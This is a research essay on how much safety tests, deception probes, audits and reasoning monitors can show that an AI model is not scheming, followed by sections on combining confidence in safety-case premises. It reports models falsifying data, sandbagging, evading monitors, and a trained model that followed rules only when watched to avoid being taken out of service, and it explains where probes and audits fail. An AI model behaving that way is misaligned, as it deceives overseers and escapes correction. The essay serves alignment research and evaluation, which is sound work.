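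In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo Research had only three days for testing, and Astra often suspected that it was being tested, so Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. This judgement implies a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about some of its own tests in 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model into crimes such as blackmail. The model had often said it was being tested. All the scenarios were variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model also knew it was being tested when it didn't say so.

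Silent awareness is a serious problem because models that mention being tested less often may still recognise just as many tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite an AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked the models about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that looked only at unprompted mentions would have thought that Opus 4.6 recognised fewer tests.

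*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six models whose internals are open to researchers. In every model, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity) distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The probe result shows that the models' internal activity differs between tests and ordinary conversations, but not that the models use this difference to decide how to behave.

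To check methods like this, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known flaw. Theirs puts a special symbol in its answer when it recognises a test, but is meant not to mention the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of method for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict whether the symbol would appear.

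The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of exam-style questions but in only 0.2% of runs in a set of staged misalignment scenarios. This limits the result, because the organism seems to have learned mainly what an exam looks like, and a schemer would need to recognise subtler signs of a test.

### How much awareness matters

Tests can still provide evidence when a schemer recognises some of them. If it recognised a random half of 1,000 tests and acted in the rest as it would outside testing, the 1,000 tests would provide as much evidence as 500 that it couldn't recognise. But a schemer may not need to recognise a test to pass it. If it can wait, it can behave well whenever it has any doubt that an opportunity is real, and misbehave only when it is sure.

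Doubt about whether an interaction is real seems easy to create and hard to remove. When Baek and colleagues told models that they were talking to real users, the models still classified between 15% and 55% of the interactions as evaluations. Versions that reasoned at length before answering were more likely to classify an interaction as an evaluation than versions that didn't.

Suspecting a test everywhere could also restrain a schemer in real use, since it would rarely find a safe moment to act. The danger comes from a schemer that can confidently identify at least some real situations. So the most useful thing to measure is how well the model can tell tests from real use.

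In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI took tasks that its staff had given to an AI coding tool and reran them in its test environment. If a task itself makes a model suspicious, the model would be suspicious in real use too, so the test is still a fair sample. If the test environment causes the suspicion, the test is misleading.

OpenAI's simulation with 54,218 tasks takes a similar approach. When another model was shown a real run and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mix of models.

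### Experiments that suppress awareness

Researchers can test more directly whether awareness of being evaluated causes good behaviour by removing that awareness and seeing what changes. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of anti-scheming training in which they edited the models' written reasoning. As Donnelly and colleagues summarise it, adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated changed how often the models took covert actions. Awareness was therefore one cause of the measured rate. This makes it harder to show that anti-scheming training works, because the results would improve whether training reduced covert actions or made the model more alert to tests.

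Other studies find weaker effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control robots, awareness of being evaluated had no systematic effect on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the episodes where it suspected an evaluation and 39% of those where it didn't, but that comparison doesn't show that suspicion caused the difference. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid anyway and did so.

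Developers can also use a technique called steering to weaken the internal activity associated with being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A summary titled *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it more willing to help with harmful requests but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

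These results are somewhat reassuring. If a model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, successfully suppressing that recognition should have made its behaviour much worse. Suppose that a schemer has a 50% chance of defeating the tests without steering, and that steering would expose half of the schemers that would otherwise defeat them. Then u falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the ceiling on the likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 4.

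How far u really falls depends on whether steering removes what a schemer would rely on, and there is reason to doubt that it does, because similar methods failed on Donnelly and colleagues' organism. A change in behaviour under steering also isn't always a sign of hidden motives, since steering can disrupt a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes made one model return empty answers.

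### Could schemers give themselves away?

A commenter on Redwood Research's essay was more optimistic and expected schemers, if they exist, to leave evidence. On this view, developers will meet weak schemers before strong ones. Some will be careless, and tests will expose them. Others may play it safe and do good work, which developers can use to build better tests for the next generation. The next model would then have to be much more capable to outwit a test on its first attempt when another model had spent a long time designing it.

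Redwood Research agrees that the weakest schemers might be easy to trick. Some tests are also hard for a schemer to pass. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which testers start a model partway through a record of its supposed misbehaviour and see whether it admits to the misbehaviour or continues it. To pass every time, a misaligned model would have to reliably tell fake records from real ones and admit to all of the fake ones but none of the real ones, and a single mistake could expose it.

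The reply works only if scheming appears first in models that aren't yet good at hiding it. Suppose that tests would have caught an earlier generation of careless schemers 90% of the time. If a later model could be a schemer only if the earlier generation was too, a clean history gives a likelihood ratio of 10 against the later model being a schemer. But if there is a 30% chance that a scheming later model was the first to scheme, the ratio falls to 1/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 2.7. Large jumps in ability between generations, or major changes in training, make a late start more likely.

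Developers also have to trust the weaker models' help. Redwood Research notes that a scheming model asked to write test situations might deliberately include giveaways. Developers might then have to use other, possibly weaker models, or check the work carefully enough to find the giveaways themselves. When a test catches a careless schemer, the developer has to find out what went wrong in training, because training the model until the bad behaviour disappears from the tests may teach it to scheme more carefully.

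The period in which schemers would be both capable and careless may be short. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also underperform on a test without being noticed when told to do so. These findings show what Astra can do on instruction and aren't evidence that it schemes, but they suggest that a scheming model of this generation could be harder to catch than the reply assumes.

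## How well do current methods detect models built to deceive?

Researchers have no known schemers to test their methods on, so they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. They test whether an auditor or an automatic detector can tell these models from others without the flaw. The detection rate is the share of flawed models that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other models that it flags.

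### From two rates to a ratio

Suppose the method raises no alarm about a model. A harmless model gets this clean result with a probability of one minus the false-alarm rate, and a flawed model gets it with a probability of one minus the detection rate. So:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − detection rate)

The ratio depends mostly on how many flawed models go undetected. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% doubles the ratio, from 9.5 to 19. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% raises it by only about 4%.

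In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's internal activity while prompts made it honest or deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With these rates in the formula, a clean result has a ratio of at least 0.99/0.04, or about 25, which is what a developer needs to lower the probability of scheming from 20% to 1%.

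However, Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at AISI and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold (*Did you lie?*, 2026). Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The ratio is then 0.99/0.268, or 3.7, which lowers a 20% probability only to 6.3%.

Both figures are rates per response, while a safety case is about a whole model. A developer that checks 1,000 responses from an honest model should expect about ten false alarms, so a single alarm isn't enough to conclude that a model is deceptive. The developer also can't multiply the ratios of many clean responses. Three clean responses would give a combined ratio of 50 if the probe's misses were independent, but a probe that can't recognise one model's way of lying will probably miss it every time. Researchers therefore have to count models instead of responses to get a rate per model.

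A detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive case higher than a random honest one, and still provide very little evidence of honesty when it raises no alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs. If 2% were also the false-alarm rate for whole runs, an honest run would be 2.3 times as likely as a deceptive one to raise no alarm (0.98/0.432). But a run has many turns. If an honest run has ten, and false alarms are independent, 18% of honest runs will set off at least one alarm and the ratio falls to 1.9. With a stricter limit of 1% per turn, the probe caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs.

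### Audits of whole models

At Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to game its reward and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

Three successes among four teams suggest a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Even if the teams would never accuse a harmless model, a clean result could be from 1.2 to about 160 times as likely from such a model as from a deceptive one. All four teams also studied the same model, so their results can't show how much detection varies between models.

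AISI's experiment did include harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability on tests. The builders made two sandbaggers by training a large model to imitate a much smaller one unless its input contained a password. They also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors.

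The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that they assigned to each model.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
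| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models. The only model they cleared was Cedar, a sandbagger. The formula gives a ratio of (1 − 1)/(1 − 0.5), or zero, so a clean verdict from this team was evidence that a model was sandbagging. In the second phase, the ratio was (1 − 2/3)/(1 − 1/2), or 0.67, so a clean verdict was still evidence of sandbagging, though weaker. Five models are far too few to take these numbers literally, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates. The rules also encouraged the auditors to exaggerate, because to win they had to assign a credence of at least 90% to every sandbagger.

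The reasons for the errors are more informative than the ratios. The auditors mainly looked for prompts that suddenly improved a model's performance, but harmless models also improved. Yew was the small model the auditors already had for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing. They expected it to be more capable than that model and became suspicious when it wasn't.

Training worked better. After the auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its performance improved sharply. The same method would have exposed Oak if they had found time to use it on hacking exercises. But training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by ten percentage points, so an improvement after training doesn't prove sandbagging.

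In an earlier practice round with cruder model organisms, the auditors raised no false alarms and caught one of the two sandbagging models. At those rates, a clean result is twice as likely from a model that isn't sandbagging as from one that is, a likelihood ratio of 2. The auditors did much worse later, when more effort went into deceiving them.

Sheshadri and colleagues' own benchmark is much larger and uses an AI investigator instead of human teams. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success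 if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The training method mattered just as much. Averaged across tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

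All 56 models in the benchmark hide something, and the investigator always submits guesses. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, and no model is ever cleared. Suppose a version of the investigator could also clear models and never accused a harmless one. With a detection rate of 58%, it would be 2.4 times as likely to clear a harmless model as one that hides something. With a rate of 22.2%, it would be 1.3 times as likely.

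### What a model's internals can add

An honest model and a lying one may give the same answer, so we can't always tell from what a model writes whether it is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set up such a case at the research organisation FAR.AI. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished nearly all the lies from the honest denials.

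The probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts. In about half of these, the model said something false, typically by contradicting a fact from earlier in the conversation. The probes then had to recognise denials by eight model organisms that each had a hidden goal. Their AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and the median across all eight was 0.908. Asking each model whether it had answered truthfully, then comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie, takes less compute and did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

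A single detection rate can be misleading. One of the eight organisms steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs but behaves normally with users on the free tier. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. A clean result is therefore about 16 times as likely from an honest model as from this one when the user is an enterprise customer, but equally likely from both when the user is on the free tier. An auditor who posed only as a free user would learn nothing from a clean result. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, which may not "believe" it has a hidden goal.

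Cooney and colleagues had found much weaker results a few months earlier. They trained 13 organisms that reasoned openly about a secret and then denied it to the user. On lies induced by prompts, two kinds of probe and a method based on answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained organisms, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest cases cleared, so chance is 0.5. If the errors are equally common in both directions, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 means that a lie is only 1.9 times as likely to be flagged as an honest answer.

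Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of those organisms and did much better on most of them, so weaker probes probably caused part of the earlier failure. A more basic problem with both studies is that the models may not be lying. A model that says the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and training may have changed its belief or taught it to give that answer automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

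To prove that a model built to deceive is lying, researchers need some way to detect the lie other than the method they are testing. They can therefore test their methods only on lies that are already detectable in some setting, and a real schemer's lies might not be.

Even after the fact, a miss can be hard to interpret. The probes scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model organism trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model didn't believe it had the hidden goal in that context, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model couldn't tell whether the model had no such belief or the probe had missed one.

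Access to a model's internals also doesn't always help an investigator. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, tools for reading or altering internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, made them admit to flaws they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

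### A model that learned to behave only when watched

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tried to create a model that schemes without showing it any examples of scheming. They trained Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights, to want to help as many people as possible over time and to treat rules as means to an end. They also taught it how oversight works, using examples in which the model acted the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

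They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in three simulated jobs where a company rule disadvantaged users. In one job, the model had to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. The model read in a file that a reviewer was monitoring the session, which was true of every training session.

The training gave the same reward to a model that always followed the rule as to one that followed it only when watched. Before training, the model followed the rule between 1 and 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on the job. Afterwards, the average gap was between 43 and 95 points. The model reasoned that a reviewer who caught it breaking the rule might have it taken out of service, which would leave future users without its help.

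A developer could easily have missed this. The model's results on a set of standard safety tests changed in some ways, including a lower honesty score, but Mitrani Hadida and colleagues doubt that the changes would have led a developer to reject it. Searching its reasoning for mentions of a test would have revealed almost nothing, because the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 0 of 915 episodes of the sales job, 1 of 720 in a second job and 12 of 1,920 in the third, or about 0.4% overall.

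When the researchers asked the fully trained model about finished episodes, however, it called them evaluations in 63% to 70% of its answers about monitored episodes and 31% to 54% of its answers about unmonitored ones. The questions may have suggested a test, so these percentages are uncertain. Still, the fact that the model rarely mentioned evaluation unprompted didn't show that it would take the episodes for real use.

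Two other methods would have caught this model. A developer could have read its reasoning, where it openly gave oversight as a reason for complying in at least 92% of the monitored episodes in which it complied. A developer could also have given it the same task twice, once with a note that nobody was watching, and compared the results, though a more suspicious schemer might not believe the note.

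The experiment shows that training can strengthen a habit of behaving well only under observation without ever rewarding the model for it. It doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce a model with this habit. The researchers chose traits they expected to lead to this behaviour, and a control model without those traits mostly didn't develop it. The recipe also failed on one other family of models.

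### Would the rates hold for a real schemer?

A model built to deceive can be easier or harder to catch than a schemer that arises by accident, depending on how researchers made it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training for one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model, which may help auditors. AISI's sandbaggers, by contrast, had learned directly to underperform, so their reasoning contained no plans for auditors to find. But their builders weren't allowed to train them to evade probes. A real schemer might be easier to catch because it has to reason about its strategy, or harder because it can adapt to the audit.

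Auditors in experiments also know more about what they are looking for than a developer would. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and AISI's auditors knew that they were looking for sandbagging. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether it is hiding anything, or what kind of behaviour to look for.

There are also few distinct organisms. The 56 models in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark have only 14 behaviours between them, and Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms come from seven designs. If a method caught all of 14 unrelated flaws, we could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 19% of such flaws. Even if it also raised no false alarms, the ratio could be as low as 5.

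Suppose that a clean result from a method has a likelihood ratio of 20 against scheming, as measured on models built to deceive. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the method doesn't transfer to real schemers, in which case they all pass. If non-schemers always pass, a ratio of 20 means that 5% of schemers pass when the method does transfer. The overall probability that a schemer passes is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%, which reduces the ratio to 1/0.24, or about 4.2. A clean result therefore lowers a 20% probability of scheming to 5.7%, instead of the 1.2% it would be with a ratio of 20.

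| Chance that the method doesn't transfer | Nominal ratio 4 | Nominal ratio 20 | Nominal ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 10 | 17 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If there is a 20% chance that a method's results on model organisms don't carry over to real schemers, making the method five times better on those organisms barely helps, because the 20% chance remains. Extra behavioural tests barely help against a schemer that can defeat them all for the same reason. A developer would gain more by testing the method on a new kind of model organism.

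The 20% is only an illustration, but it doesn't seem pessimistic. Cooney and colleagues' detectors lost most of their value when the lies came from training instead of prompts, and that is probably a smaller change than going from model organisms to real schemers.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A monitor can also search a model's written reasoning for bad intentions. This method performed best in Cooney and colleagues' experiment, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4.6 if the false positive and false negative rates are equal. But they deliberately built model organisms whose secrets appeared in their reasoning, so the result makes the method look better than it is.

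Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* define monitorability as how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour its written reasoning contains. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decrease was "substantial" and held for most output lengths.

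When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that these results come mostly from tests with such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

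Astra may therefore be better behaved than its predecessor, but a clean record from it may be weaker evidence that it isn't scheming. Suppose a monitor with no false alarms would have caught 90% of schemers among earlier models. A clean record was then 10 times as likely from a model that wasn't scheming as from one that was. If the monitor would catch only 60% of schemers among newer models, that ratio falls to 2.5, however few of the newer models scheme.

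Models' reasoning could become harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers" in Astra. This design can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says its own results show the importance of auditing techniques that don't depend on written reasoning.

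### Would the evidence persuade anyone else?

The main alternative to written reasoning is evidence from a model's internals, which may be hard for outsiders to accept. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that people won't take drastic action, such as withdrawing a valuable model, based on internals alone. He imagines a tool that reads a model's internals and predicts that an action would have terrible consequences, which the model probably intends. He doubts that this prediction would convince the people who matter if humans still can't see what is wrong with the action after someone explains it, even if the tool has very good scientific support.

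In AISI's auditing game, probes correctly gave the model Cedar high deception scores on many tasks. But the auditors couldn't be sure what the probes were responding to, partly because double negatives also set them off in other models, and they cleared Cedar despite the high scores. If specialists who had trained the probes themselves didn't trust them, a company's board or a regulator probably wouldn't either.

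Greenblatt still sees several uses for methods that examine a model's internals. They might help investigators find a situation where the model does something obviously bad. They could also support one interpretation of bad behaviour over another. Staff who trust the method could take extra precautions, and a company could commit to act on a particular signal.

Greenblatt also suggests using a detector to develop better training methods, or even training a model against it. A commenter objected that this would probably teach the model to hide its misalignment from the detector. Greenblatt's answer depends on the detector being robust, which hasn't been shown for any detector described here.

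Other readers thought he was too pessimistic about persuasion. One compared a model's internals to recordings of brain activity, which doctors act on even when a patient has no visible symptoms. Doctors trust those recordings because they could compare many patients' recordings with later illness, and nobody has a comparable record of schemers. Another reader suggested that an alarm from a good probe would start an investigation, which could then produce evidence anyone can understand. This seems right for models that misbehave when investigators find the right situation, but it doesn't help with a schemer that never misbehaves in any situation they try.

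Greenblatt writes about proving that a model is misaligned, but a developer that wants to prove its model is not misaligned faces a similar difficulty. When a probe finds no deception, that result is only as convincing as the probe's detection rate. Outsiders can check that rate only if the developer lets them test the probe on models built to deceive that were not used to develop it.

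## What happens to confidence when every premise must be true?

A clean audit supports only part of an argument that a model isn't scheming. The developer also has to claim that the auditors examined the version customers will use, that their method works on real schemers, and perhaps that the model won't start scheming later. An argument that needs all of these premises fails if any of them is false. The developer can be fairly sure of each premise and still have good reason to doubt that they are all true.

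### Two rules for combining premises

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method, describe two simple rules for combining confidence in several premises, where confidence is the probability an assessor gives to a premise being true.

Suppose that a claim needs three premises, and that the assessor's confidence in them is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The product rule multiplies these numbers:

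0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

For any two premises, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If the truth of A makes no difference to the probability of B, then P(B | A) is just P(B), and we can multiply our confidence in A by our confidence in B to get our confidence that both are true. We can add the third premise in the same way.

The other rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a premise is one minus the confidence in it. Here the doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The probability that at least one premise is false can't be more than their sum, because the sum counts every possible situation in which a premise is false, and counts a situation twice if two premises are false in it. So:

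confidence that all three are true ≥ 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30

Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, the weakest premise is false in 40, and the other two are false in 10 and 20. If these groups don't overlap, some premise is false in 70 and all three are true in the other 30. If the groups of 10 and 20 both lie inside the group of 40, all three premises are true in 60, which is the maximum because the weakest premise alone rules out 40.

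The same three confidences are compatible with a combined confidence anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60. Multiplying them, which assumes the premises are independent, gives 0.43. The combined confidence can be lower than this product if the premises tend to fail in different situations. For example, one premise might be that the company's checks are strict enough to catch sabotage, and another that they are lax enough for staff not to bypass them.

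Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both rules to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, but they made a mistake about the sum of doubts. They wrote that the sum is exact if the premises fail independently, and that the lower bound assumes independence. If two independent premises each have a doubt of 0.1, the probability that at least one is false is 0.19, not 0.20, because the sum counts the 0.01 probability that both are false twice. The sum is exact only when at most one premise can be false at a time, and the bound holds however the premises are related. A developer that followed Barrett and colleagues would stop using the bound if it found that its premises were not independent, which is when the product becomes unreliable and the bound is most useful.

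### A small case with seven parts

Barrett and colleagues took their example from a template for arguing that an AI system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies partly on a quick reaction. One of its claims is that the company would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three premises support this:

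- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (0.6).
- The company updates its safety case within five days of detecting one (0.9).
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the safety case failing (0.8).

The numbers are only illustrative. Barrett and colleagues also assign probabilities to four side-claims, which are conditions that a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning depends on. For example, a successful drill of the shutdown procedure is good evidence only if staff would follow the same procedure in a real emergency. Including the side-claims lowers the product from 0.43 to about 0.2. The doubts add up to more than one, so the lower bound is zero.

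To be 95% confident in the claim, the company would have to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven components, because a total doubt of 5% split equally among them leaves about 0.7% for each. The product rule gives almost the same answer, because two components are rarely both false when the doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely difficult to reach, and these seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

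| Number of premises | Confidence if each is at 95% (product) | Lower bound if each is at 95% | Needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0% | 99.9% |

If an argument needs twenty independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is only 36%. If instead the only reason to doubt any of them is a 5% chance that the company's records are false, that probability is 95%. For given levels of confidence in the premises, a shared reason for doubt makes this kind of argument more likely to hold, but it weakens a set of arguments that each support the claim separately. With twenty premises, whether the doubts overlap can matter more than how likely any single premise is.

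### A failed argument can have a true conclusion

If a premise is false, the argument doesn't prove that the model is safe, but the model may still be safe. A developer that is 36% confident in its argument therefore shouldn't conclude that its model has a 64% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose that an audit has raised no alarm about a model, and the developer concludes that the model won't scheme. It relies on four premises:

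- The auditors examined the version that the company will use (99%).
- They carried out the audit correctly (95%).
- The audit would have raised an alarm about any model that was already scheming (80%).
- The model won't start scheming after the audit (80%).

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. The product is 0.60. Suppose also that when the argument fails, there is still a 90% chance that the model is safe. Then:

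P(safe) = P(argument sound) × P(safe | sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(safe | unsound)

which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The sum of doubts and the weakest premise put confidence in the argument somewhere between 54% and 80%. If the 90% stays fixed, the probability that the model is safe only ranges from 95.4% to 98%.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an equivalent formula for risk. In this example, the remaining 4% risk is the 40% chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the 10% risk if it is. Reducing the risk to 1% would take 90% confidence in the argument, and reducing it to 0.1% would take 99%. The developer also has to justify the 10%, which is roughly the risk it would have assigned without the audit, so justifying it raises all the same disagreements about priors.

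*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes a similar point about arguments that a risk is very small, like the ones physicists gave that a particle collider wouldn't destroy the Earth. When someone argues that a disaster has a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger than the probability they calculated.

Suppose the calculation in a safety case gives a one in ten million chance that a model will cause a disaster, the illustrative limit that Buhl and colleagues use. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake, and that the risk is 1% if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the risk, making the total about 100 times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would hardly change the total, but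 halving the chance of a serious mistake would nearly halve it.

Developers can sometimes gain confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most some percentage. They compare confidence in a safety case to a weather forecaster's track record. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days when the forecaster predicts sun, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. A developer might likewise be 95% confident in a claim about probability, such as that a risk is at most 0.1%. If the risk would be 5% when the developer is wrong, the overall risk could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. Most of that comes from the 5% chance of being wrong, so quoting only the 0.1% would be misleading.

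### Are longer arguments unfairly penalised?

Under both rules, adding any uncertain premise lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues object that a more thorough safety case therefore tends to score lower than a sloppy one.

A safety case that leaves out a premise it needs gets a higher score than one that states it, because it implicitly gives the missing premise a confidence of 100%. Leaving the premise out doesn't make it any more likely to be true, so I think the difference in scores is partly a flaw in the shorter, sloppier case.

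The objection is stronger when an assessor divides one premise into several. Suppose a premise held with 90% confidence splits into three independent parts. Each part should get about 96.5%, so that their product is still 90%. An assessor who gives each part 90% ends up with 73%, although nothing about the system has changed. Earlier versions of Assurance 2.0 let assessors multiply the result by a factor that rewards arguments with smaller, better-justified steps. This avoids some silly results, but Barrett and colleagues point out that it also makes the total more subjective.

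Looking for problems can also raise confidence. A defeater is a specific reason why a premise or a step of reasoning might be wrong, and Assurance 2.0 requires developers to resolve each one or explicitly accept it as a small remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether ruling out a defeater should merely restore the original confidence or increase it. Under probability theory, confidence should increase if the assessor had already allowed for the problem. Suppose confidence was 90%, and four points of the 10% doubt came from a possible bug in the monitoring code. Once the developer rules out the bug, confidence rises to 90/96, or about 94%. If nobody had thought of the bug, learning of the possibility would lower confidence, and ruling it out might only restore the original level.

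Bloomfield and Rushby now think that both rules give results too low to be of much use, and they recommend them only for certain kinds of argument. When an argument deals with separate hazards, they use a weighted average instead. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, and an assessor is 90% confident that the system deals with it. Another accounts for 30%, with 95% confidence, and everything else accounts for 10%, with 80% confidence. The weighted average is 90.5%, while the product is only 68%. They then multiply the average by their confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

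The average measures how much of the original concern the developer has dealt with. This seems reasonable for hazards that arise by chance, such as faulty sensors, but it is a poor guide to scheming. Suppose a model could do harm in ten equally worrying ways, and the developer has certainly blocked nine and certainly left the tenth open. The average is 90%, but a schemer that knows which way is open can use it.

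### Related premises and missing stages

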